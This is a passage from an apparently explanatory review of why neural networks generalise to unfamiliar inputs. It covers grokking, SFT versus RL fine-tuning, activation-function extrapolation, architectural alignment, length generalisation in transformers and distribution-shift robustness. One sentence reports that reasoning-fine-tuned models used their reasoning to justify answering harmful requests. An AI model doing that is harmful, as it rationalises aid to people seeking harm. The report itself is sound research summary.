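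### Where the theory stops

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery* that most theorems about implicit bias cover linear models or extremely wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, each parameter barely moves during training. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed by its starting parameters, and the derivation above still applies, except that gradient descent reaches the solution closest to the starting parameters instead of the smallest one.

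Practical networks change their features as they learn. The computer scientist Boaz Barak told Communications of the ACM that this is an important part of their success and that explaining it requires going beyond the fixed-feature theory. In the same article, the learning theorist Roi Livni said that efforts to characterise a bias towards smoother solutions had failed, and left open whether there is anything to find.

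Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the first layer of a network of any depth learns to respond almost only to the input directions that affect the label. A shift in any other direction would therefore barely change the network's output. They assume that the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, that the label depends on only a few of those directions, that training includes a tiny penalty on the first layer's weights, and that it ends at a point where the loss is flat or nearly flat and has no steep way down. But the theorem concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, in which every irrelevant direction varies, so it does not cover a pixel that is red in every photograph.

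The theory starts from the observation that a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new inputs. This does not carry over to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from pictures. Marion and Wu (2026) explain in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model that minimises its training loss perfectly produces near-copies of its training images. Practical models make new images because training stops before copying begins. The time until copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images, so with a large collection nobody trains for long enough to reach it.

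### Grokking

Training can also reach one solution that fits the training data and later move to another. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small transformers learned every training entry in an arithmetic table but did badly on the remaining entries. After the transformers had trained for many times longer, their accuracy on the remaining entries jumped to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

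In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. They trained it on 30% of all sums a + b, taking remainders on division by 113. The network turned the numbers into angles. For each of a few frequencies k, it represented a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, did the same for b, and combined the two with the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. It then scored each possible answer c by

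cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score equals 1 when c is correct. A wrong answer may score close to 1 at one frequency but not at every frequency, so the correct answer has the highest total.

The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the circuit while keeping the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last phase. Weight decay drove the change, because the circuit fits the training sums with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks in these experiments did not grok.

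Nanda and colleagues held out sums at random, so the test sums were new combinations of familiar numbers. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained transformers on invented facts and on questions that require two facts. A composition question chains the two facts, such as asking for the birthplace of someone's wife. A comparison question compares them, such as asking which of two people is older. The out-of-distribution questions used facts that had appeared in training, but never as part of a two-fact question.

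On both tasks the networks grokked new questions about facts they had practised combining. They also learned to answer the OOD questions on comparison, but almost never on composition, however long training continued. Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the networks stored facts. A network compares two ages by looking up both at once in its lower layers, where it stores every fact. It chains two facts by looking up the first in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers, so the upper layers need their own copies. During training, they never acquired copies of facts that had appeared only alone. OOD composition began to improve when the lower and upper layers shared their weights.

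Long training can therefore replace memorised answers with a general procedure, but the procedure reaches only as far as the training questions required.

### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Language models first learn to predict text from a huge collection (pretraining), then train further on particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked answers word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both usually use gradient descent, but with different losses and different text.

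Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Both methods started from the same briefly fine-tuned version of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used the same amount of computation. The table shows percentage accuracy on the changed tasks.

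| Task | Change at test | Start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images | Card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | Direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | Direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images | Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from images | Cities other than New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

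The collapse after fine-tuning is more striking than most of the gains from RL. On the text card game, RL raised the model's score by about 6 points when the model could check and revise its answer ten times, but by only half a point when it could do so once. RL also failed without some fine-tuning first, because the untuned model's rambling answers gave it nothing to reward. It failed too when it started from a heavily fine-tuned model.

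Other work found the same ranking. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that RL beat SFT in legal translation, and it cites a study of medical questions in which RL was 8 points ahead on OOD data. But researchers who reproduced the card-game result have mostly concluded that the slogan is too simple.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalizes poorly when the training prompts never vary. They fine-tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the moves always named "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt renamed the moves, success fell to zero. But the models could still solve the puzzles. One scored 93% on the new prompt when Lin and colleagues accepted the old words as answers. Training with randomly chosen names for the moves raised success with unseen names to between 84%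 and 92%. Adding worked reasoning to the training answers raised it to 97% or more, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning.

An instruction that never varies is like the feature that is always 1. It does not help predict the answer, so training removes its influence. People want this result for the red pixel, but it is a failure for the value of a jack, because the intended function depends on the jack's value and not on the pixel.

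The result also depends on when SFT stops. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy on the card game throughout SFT. OOD accuracy peaked early and then fell, while accuracy on the training rule kept rising. RL mostly restored the lost OOD accuracy and rarely raised it above the early peak. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on broader mathematics, the average OOD score fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 by the end of SFT, then rose to 54.6 after RL. One reason Jin and colleagues give is that many card problems have several solutions, and SFT penalises correct answers that differ from the one in the data, whereas RL rewards them.

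Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found nearly the opposite curve. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. Scores on several other subjects dipped early, then recovered and passed the starting level. After eight passes through the data, the model's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science. Weaker models gained little, and some copied only the length of the reasoning. Unwanted habits transferred too, and the trained models used their reasoning to justify answering harmful requests. Differences in models and data probably explain why the two curves differ, but nobody seems to have shown which difference matters.

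Many comparisons also gave RL more data. In a typical run, RL trains on eight attempts at each problem, while SFT trains on one correct answer. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Giving SFT as many correct answers as RL had used, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts closed it, perhaps because they contain useful steps. SFT overtook RL when 90% of the answers came from a model already trained with RL and 10% from a larger model.

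Much of RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it produces to learn from, and fine-tuning on those answers can capture it. Someone still has to run RL to get the data, and Lin and colleagues likewise took their worked reasoning from an RL-trained model. Fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning also isn't always enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reasoning generated from templates. Its accuracy fell sharply on problems larger than those in training, and RL held up better. Some disagreements come from software bugs, which produced some of the reported improvements over plain SFT followed by RL, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

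### New skills or old ones recombined

If RL can reward only what a model already produces, it might only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

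Results differ when the training problems require combining skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings and then used RL on problems that apply one operation to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two operations. Neither next-word training on the same data nor RL on single operations achieved this. Yuan and colleagues argue that the result with many attempts holds only on tasks where the base model is already fairly good.

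Several other experiments also indicate that models need practice at combining skills. In experiments by He and colleagues, RL on single operations, such as one insertion into a list, barely improved performance on long sequences of operations, whereas RL on sequences improved performance on both. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems needing both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part ones from 40% to 69%. These findings resemble the grokking result, in which the network could not use facts in the second step of a chain if it had never practised combining them.

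It is less clear whether RL can also create new methods. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, fine-tuned a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or in a random mixture of the two, and then applied RL to longer puzzles. No new method appeared, but models that knew both methods learned which puzzles suited which method and reached at least 95%, while models that knew only one levelled off at 50% to 60%.

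Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) saw a new strategy appear during RL, as they report in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Their small transformer first learned single steps for shortening strings of symbols, then had to reduce long strings to one target symbol within 256 tokens (units of text). On the hardest problems, the step-by-step method did not fit within the limit, and the pretrained model solved none of them even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved them reliably within 16 attempts because it had learned to compress several steps into one. A 4-billion-parameter language model did something similar when simplifying logic circuits. On 7 of 9 circuits, it correctly applied a compressed step that training had never required.

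The length limit may explain the disagreement. It made the old method useless on hard problems, so only something new could earn a reward. In the puzzles that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the known methods still worked. The new steps also combined old ones. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining data so that shortening steps were just as common but followed one another less often, RL largely failed to find the compressed versions.

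## Architecture as the explanation: when a network's structure matches the task

A network's architecture determines which functions it can represent and which it represents easily, and training favours the easy ones. On this explanation, a network gets unfamiliar inputs right when its built-in operations resemble those that generate the right answers, because the pattern it learned on familiar inputs then extends correctly to unfamiliar ones. The effect is easiest to see in networks whose operations match the task poorly.

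### A straight line where the truth curves

Suppose a network learns f(x) = x² from examples with x between −3 and 3, and then receives x = 6. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, analyse this case for several activation functions. A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes a function made of straight pieces, since each hidden unit adds one bend and is straight on both sides of it. Inside the training range, many short pieces approximate the curve well. Beyond x = 3 no example calls for another bend, so the last piece continues for ever. Its slope is close to that of x² at 3, which is 6, so the network computes roughly

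6x − 9

At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900.

More data from the same range does not help a network outside that range. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units on between 5 and 150 points. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better positions, all within that range.

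Other activation functions continue the curve differently. With sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, the output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, the output approached a straight line on both sides. At x = 200 it was about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. All three networks had fitted the training range almost exactly.

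A function with finitely many bends eventually becomes straight, but the bends could lie far outside the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that gradient descent does not put them there, at least in extremely wide two-layer ReLU networks. Along any direction from the origin, the slope at distance t differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/t. In experiments with networks of various widths and depths, a straight line fitted the outputs beyond the training range with an R² above 0.99.

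The same property produces success when the true function is straight outside the training range. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces that meet at 0, and according to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network trained on a range that includes 0 continues it beyond that range with almost no error. They note that the network must be able to represent the true function, and that the training data must also distinguish it from the other functions the network can represent. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will not produce the other forty-seven. Xu and colleagues similarly found that networks continued linear functions of several variables correctly when the training inputs covered every direction from the origin, but did much worse when one coordinate never changed or some coordinates were always negative.

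Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. That seems right for exact numerical answers but too strict for classification. If the task were only to say whether x² is more than 20, a model that approximated x² with the line 6x − 9 would be wrong between x = 4.47 and x = 4.83 but right for every larger x.

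### Falling back on a constant

Classifiers with high-dimensional inputs often make more cautious predictions than they would by extending a line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as images or texts became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. The pattern held across eight datasets, for convolutional networks and transformers, though not for inputs designed to fool the network.

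Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the signal inside the network. After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to the directions that training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. Together, the biases produce something close to the best constant prediction.

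One can use a network's tendency to fall back on averages to make it abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same label gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that predicts these averages therefore abstains, because 0 is the highest reward it predicts.

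The straight line comes from a network fitted to x², whose output can grow without limit, while the constant comes from a classifier, whose outputs are probabilities. Neither network computes the right function on distant inputs. When a network does get such inputs right, something about the particular task must suit it.

### The same training score, a different continuation

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) kept the training data the same and varied how well the model matched the task. They call the combined choice of input representation, label representation and model class a "structural commitment".

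In one experiment, a network was trained on sin(x) for x between −π and π and tested between π and 3π. When the input was x itself, the average error was 0.3% of the average size of the true values inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An identical network that received sin x and cos x instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and x and x + 2π give the same point, so the test inputs were no longer new. This success is unsurprising, since one of the two inputs is also the answer. The more important result is that both networks had the same error inside the training range, so that error could not show which one would fail outside it. The same change of inputs reduced the error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, from 226.2% to 0.1% outside the training range, with no change to its weights.

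A second experiment changed the labels too. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are both 1 at x = 1 and both 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. The logarithm of x² is a straight line when plotted against log x, while the logarithm of 4^(x−1) is a straight line when plotted against x. Aguilar and colleagues fitted straight lines to noisy examples between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10.

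| True function | Straight line relates | Error from 1 to 2 | Error from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | log y to log x | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| x² | log y to x | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| 4^(x−1) | log y to x | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | log y to log x | 3.1% | 99.8% |

The class of models also mattered. On x², even after taking logarithms of both the input and the output, a neural network had an error of 83.3% outside the training range because it did not use the fact that the transformed data lay on a line. Aguilar and colleagues report the same dependence on structural assumptions in chemical reactions, planetary orbits, gene detection across species, and tissue images from different hospitals.

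Testing models more carefully on held-out data from the training range cannot always solve the problem. Suppose two candidate functions differ by ε there (as a root mean square) and the noise has standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any test based on n examples has, for at least one of the two functions, a probability of at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

of identifying it when it is the true one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of σ and n is 100, this is 52%. A few examples from just outside the range can be worth far more, because the functions start to separate there.

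### Built-in symmetry

An architecture can carry a commitment of this kind without anyone transforming the data by hand. A convolutional layer, the main component of many image networks, applies one small filter at every position in an image. Each output therefore depends only on nearby pixels, a property called locality. The layer is also translation equivariant, which means that shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. For a network M and a shift U,

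M(Ux) = U M(x)

If a classifier then averages over all positions, the shift no longer affects the answer. A cat in the corner gets the same label as it would in the centre, even if every cat in the training photographs was in the centre.

Exact symmetry would also rule out the classifier that reverses its answers when the top-left pixel is not red. If shifting an image never changes a network's output, the network cannot represent a rule about one particular corner. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that real convolutional networks commonly break this exact symmetry by padding images with zeros, which marks where the edges are.

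An exact symmetry holds at any distance from the training data because it is an algebraic fact about the network, not an estimate. But Rocha and colleagues stress that it covers only the changes built into the network. Exact shift symmetry does not guarantee that a network will recognize a cat that is larger than usual or upside down.

### Networks shaped like an algorithm

Some tasks have a known step-by-step solution, and a network can have the same steps. A graph network works on points (nodes) joined by links, and repeatedly updates each node using its neighbours and a small learned network. Xu and colleagues studied how well such networks find shortest paths. The classic Bellman-Ford algorithm updates the distance from the starting point to a node u by the rule

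d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_(k−1)(v) + w(v, u)]

where w(v, u) is the length of the link from v to u. If u has neighbours at distances 3 and 5, and the links from them have lengths 4 and 1, the new distance is the smaller of 7 and 6.

If the graph network also takes a minimum over neighbours, its learned part only has to add two numbers. Addition is linear, and ReLU networks continue linear functions correctly outside the training range, so the whole network can work on larger graphs and longer links than those in its training data. The more common design adds up the neighbours' contributions, so its learned part has to approximate the minimum, which is not linear, and the approximation fails outside the training range. In experiments, the choice between these designs made a large difference on unfamiliar graphs and a much smaller one on familiar graphs. Xu and colleagues use the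 term "linear algorithmic alignment" for a match between network and task that leaves only a linear function to learn. They prove that it produces success on unfamiliar graphs in one simple case, finding the largest number of links at any node.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect as matching the architecture to the task. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network must normally learn how the pull depends on mass and distance. Xu and colleagues instead supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one multiplied by the displacement between them and divided by the cube of the distance. This adds no information, but it leaves the network only linear steps to learn. Predictions for unseen masses and distances improved.

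Networks whose structure matched the task still needed varied training data. Those with a built-in maximum operation were worse at finding the largest number of links on any node when all their training graphs were rings, where every node has exactly two links.

### Longer inputs than in training

In a transformer's attention layer, each position gathers information from earlier positions that meet some condition, and the same weights work on a sequence of any length. Weiss and colleagues designed the programming language RASP in 2021 to describe what such layers can compute. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines a restricted version, RASP-L, which excludes operations that would need different weights at different lengths, such as finding the middle of a sequence.

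Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that fail on longer inputs. This is again a preference for simplicity, but here a simple solution is one that takes a short program to write in the transformer's own operations.

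Their simplest example is counting. The prompt contains two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the transformer has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then an end marker. The following procedure gives the next symbol:

1. Find the most recent start marker and read the two numbers after it, a and b.
2. Look at the latest symbol. If it is the one that closes the prompt, write a. If it is b, write the end marker.
3. Otherwise, write the latest number plus one.

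None of these steps depends on how long the sequence is. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150, the longest tested. The longer sequences contained no new numbers, because the short training sequences could start anywhere in the full range. Transformers trained on sequences of a single length failed on longer ones.

Transformers trained to copy strings of up to 40 symbols copied 50 distinct symbols perfectly, but they failed on longer strings with only two different symbols. When every symbol is distinct, as in "a c d b", a transformer that has just written "c" can find the earlier "c" and write whatever came after it. This does not work for "a b a a b", because "a" is followed sometimes by "b" and sometimes by "a". The transformer would have to keep track of its position, which requires arithmetic that RASP-L excludes.

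Addition also failed until Zhou and colleagues changed how the problems were written. They reversed the digits of the answer, so that each carry came before the digit that needed it, and added markers to show which digits belonged together. Once training included sums of more than 40 digits, most of the networks added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible chains of carries. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from a better fit between the architecture and the format of the task.

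Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They use a language called C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. Their idealised learner chooses nearly the smallest transformer that fits every input up to length n/2, under a stated measure of size. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is also correct on every input up to length n. This is because limiting the transformers' size leaves finitely many possible algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so long enough training inputs rule them all out.

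Huang and colleagues also proved that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of any length. They then trained transformers on 17 simple string patterns. The networks handled longer strings for the 13 patterns that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an algorithm that decides whether a C-RASP program exists for a given regular language, meaning a string pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. A program exists for strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" but not for the similar pattern built from "ab" and "aabb", and transformers' success on longer strings differed sharply between the two. Across 125 patterns, with transformers trained on strings of length up to 50 and tested on lengths up to 500, the existence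 of a program predicted success well. Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the longest strings and plotted the best run for each pattern, so the results are evidence of what transformers can learn rather than what they usually learn.

The theorem also does not specify how large "large enough" is. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general. A short program can also be hard to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together, so it may not learn the short program.

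Still, changing the architecture changes the results in the expected direction. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. These looped transformers did better than standard ones on inputs longer than those in training, on tasks including copying, addition and parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s).

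### New images from old patches

Architecture may also help explain why diffusion models produce new images, even though a model that perfectly minimised its training loss would copy its training images. Kamb and Ganguli calculated what the best possible denoiser would do if it had to be local and translation equivariant.

Without these constraints, each step pulls the whole image towards the training images it most resembles, and the pull strengthens as the image nears one of them, until it becomes a copy. With locality, each pixel changes according to its own neighbourhood, so different parts of the picture can approach different training images. Equivariance alone would produce only shifted copies of training images, but combined with locality it allows a patch from anywhere in a training image to appear anywhere in the new one. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together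 where they overlap.

After adjusting only the size of the neighbourhood at each stage, Kamb and Ganguli could predict the image that a trained convolutional model would make from given noise. The median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image collections. The theory also explains a well-known fault, pictures of people or animals with the wrong number of limbs. The neighbourhoods are small late in the process, so the number of arms elsewhere in the picture doesn't affect whether a patch becomes an arm.

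This may work because there are far fewer possible patches than possible images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which extends the theory to data made of discrete symbols, notes that locality reduces the number of patterns to learn from K^(H·W) to K^(w²), for K symbols, images of H by W and patches of w by w. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels but only 512 patches of 3 by 3, so even a small dataset can contain all the patches that matter. The advantage fades as the patches grow or the dataset shrinks.

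For models that also use attention, which links distant parts of an image, the median r² fell to about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. This weakens the explanation for the systems people use. Early stopping could also explain the lack of copies, but as Marion and Wu point out, pure noise is not a copy either, so a lack of copies doesn't explain why half-trained models make convincing pictures. That question remains open, and locality may be part of the answer.

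### General architectures and what pretraining adds

The history of the field seems to count against architecture as the explanation. Transformers do not build in locality, yet they have displaced more specialised designs in many areas. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes them as making the fewest assumptions about the structure of data. It concludes that, with enough pretraining data, learned inductive biases can outperform human-designed ones.

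One reply is that the match still matters but pretraining can create it. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining on broad data supplies useful nonlinear features, which leaves later training with a task closer to linear. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) provides some direct evidence that pretraining builds structure into the weights. The more noise the researchers added to the pretrained weights before fine-tuning, the less pretraining helped. For two of the tasks, shuffling the weights within each layer also greatly hurt performance, even though it kept the same values, so the benefit there depended on how the weights were arranged.

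*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pretraining can supply the structure large language models would need to escape the limits on longer inputs. The tasks were copying and retrieving a symbol next to a given one. Pretraining changed what models were good at. Models with up to 70 billion parameters found it easier to retrieve the symbol after a given one than the symbol before it, although C-RASP predicts no difference. They also copied strings of up to 50 repeated symbols almost perfectly, which C-RASP does not predict.

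Harder tests showed the same limits. When the models copied about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin, their errors almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the text, where looking up the previous occurrence fails. Veitsman and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on up to 200. The model was perfect on every task with a C-RASP program and worse on every task without one. Fine-tuning also removed the difference between the two directions.

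This is fairly good evidence that pretraining did not remove the architecture's limits in these models, but the fine-tuning experiment used only one small model. Veitsman and colleagues ask whether the limits matter for larger models, whose training inputs may already be longer than most people need. A model can also avoid some of these limits by calling a program to copy text, or by writing down intermediate steps. Zhou and colleagues got transformers to solve parity on longer strings by training them to record, after each 1, whether the count so far was odd or even. Each new symbol then required only one step of the calculation, which a transformer can do at any length.

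## Training data as the explanation: breadth and coverage

Much apparent success on unfamiliar inputs may be due to training data that already covered similar ones. An input that looks new to a person may contain little that is new to a system trained on a large part of the web. Similarly, if a transformer fails on strings longer than those in its training data, nobody will notice as long as the training strings were longer than any that people use. Broad data can also help with inputs that really are new, because it excludes wrong rules that would have fit narrower data.

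### Familiar inputs and broken shortcuts

Coverage is the extent to which training data contain the features, or combinations of features, needed to handle a test input. A sketch of a dog differs from everything in a collection of photographs, but a system trained on web images has probably processed many sketches, including some of dogs. If it labels the new sketch correctly, learning theory's account of familiar inputs may be enough to explain why.

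Varied data can also keep a model from learning shortcuts. If a feature doesn't predict the label in part of the training data, a rule that relies on that feature won't fit all of the data, and training has to produce a different rule. The model can then succeed even on inputs with features that never appeared in training.

The cat-and-dog classifier with the red corner pixel shows the difference. Suppose the pixel's colour now varies between training photographs, independently of the animal, and the test photograph has a yellow pixel. The pixel is not strictly a shortcut, but varying its colour removes the wrong rule just as variation removes a shortcut.

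| Colours in training | "Reversed if not red" | "Reversed if yellow" | Is yellow new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Fits | Fits | Yes |
| Red, blue, green | Does not fit | Fits | Yes |
| Red, blue, green, yellow | Does not fit | Does not fit | No |

If the training data includes all four colours, it covers the yellow pixel. If it includes only red, blue and green, yellow is still new, but the data rules out one way of getting it wrong. A classifier trained on those three colours would probably be right about yellow too, though that would depend partly on its inductive bias, since the rule "reversed if yellow" still fits all its training data.

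Even rare counterexamples can remove a shortcut, but training then takes longer. Gradient descent from zero gave the linear model ua + vb equal weights when b always matched the animal, a. If b equals −a in even one photograph, an exact fit requires u + v = 1 and u − v = 1, so v must be 0. But if b equals −a in only 1% of photographs and the step size is 0.5, v rises to 0.49 on the first step and then takes about 69 steps to halve, so a short training run would leave most of the shortcut in place.

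Lin and colleagues succeeded with random move names in Sokoban. This is a fairly clean case of breaking a shortcut, because no fixed set of names fitted all the training data.

More training data does not help if the shortcut still works in it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes an experiment on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the label. Standard methods did well on collections where colour and label were linked in the usual direction and badly on one where the link was reversed. Adding a training collection with a weaker link in the usual direction left a large gap between worst-case and typical performance, while adding one with a reversed link closed most of that gap. Some of the gain may come from coverage, though, because the added collection resembled the hardest test.

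### Separating robustness from accuracy

Testing whether broad data help on OOD inputs requires a measure that separates this benefit from better performance overall. Suppose model A classifies 80% of standard test photographs correctly and 75% of photographs from another source, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy falls by 14 points from the first to the second, while A's falls by only 5.

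Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness to deal with this. They took models trained on ImageNet without any special measures and fitted a curve β, which gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted test from a given accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

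where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test. If ordinary models with 80% on the standard test get 70% on the shifted one, model A has an effective robustness of 5 points.

Across 204 models, including 86 designed to be robust, only training on larger and more diverse datasets improved effective robustness on several kinds of natural change (new photographs rather than digitally altered ones). The gains were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

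More data without new variety did not improve effective robustness. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random samples of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of the whole. Accuracy fell on both tests, but effective robustness did not change. Removing most of the classes did not change it either.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is a useful measure only if ordinary models follow a common curve. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and found that models often do follow one. They plotted OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy after applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

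The points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2, a test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, training time or number of examples moved models along the line but not off it.

A simple theoretical case shows how such a line can arise. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the inputs form a round cloud with its centre at yμ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier that measures inputs along a direction θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the centre move to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and let the standard deviation become γσ. The accuracy becomes

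Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / γσ)

In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it, so θ·Δ is only about 1/√d. Without that term, Φ⁻¹ of the new accuracy is α/γ times Φ⁻¹ of the old one. If α/γ is 0.7, classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% fall to about 82%, 88% and 95%, which leaves their order unchanged.

The derivation also suggests how other data could lift a model above the line. Such data may contain information about Δ, in which case θ is no longer independent of Δ. Miller and colleagues observed this effect only sometimes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, but stayed on the ordinary one for satellite images. They conjecture that ImageNet's many viewpoints help with a camera in a new position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.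 If so, broader data help only when they vary in the same way that the test inputs differ from the original training data.

### When the line breaks

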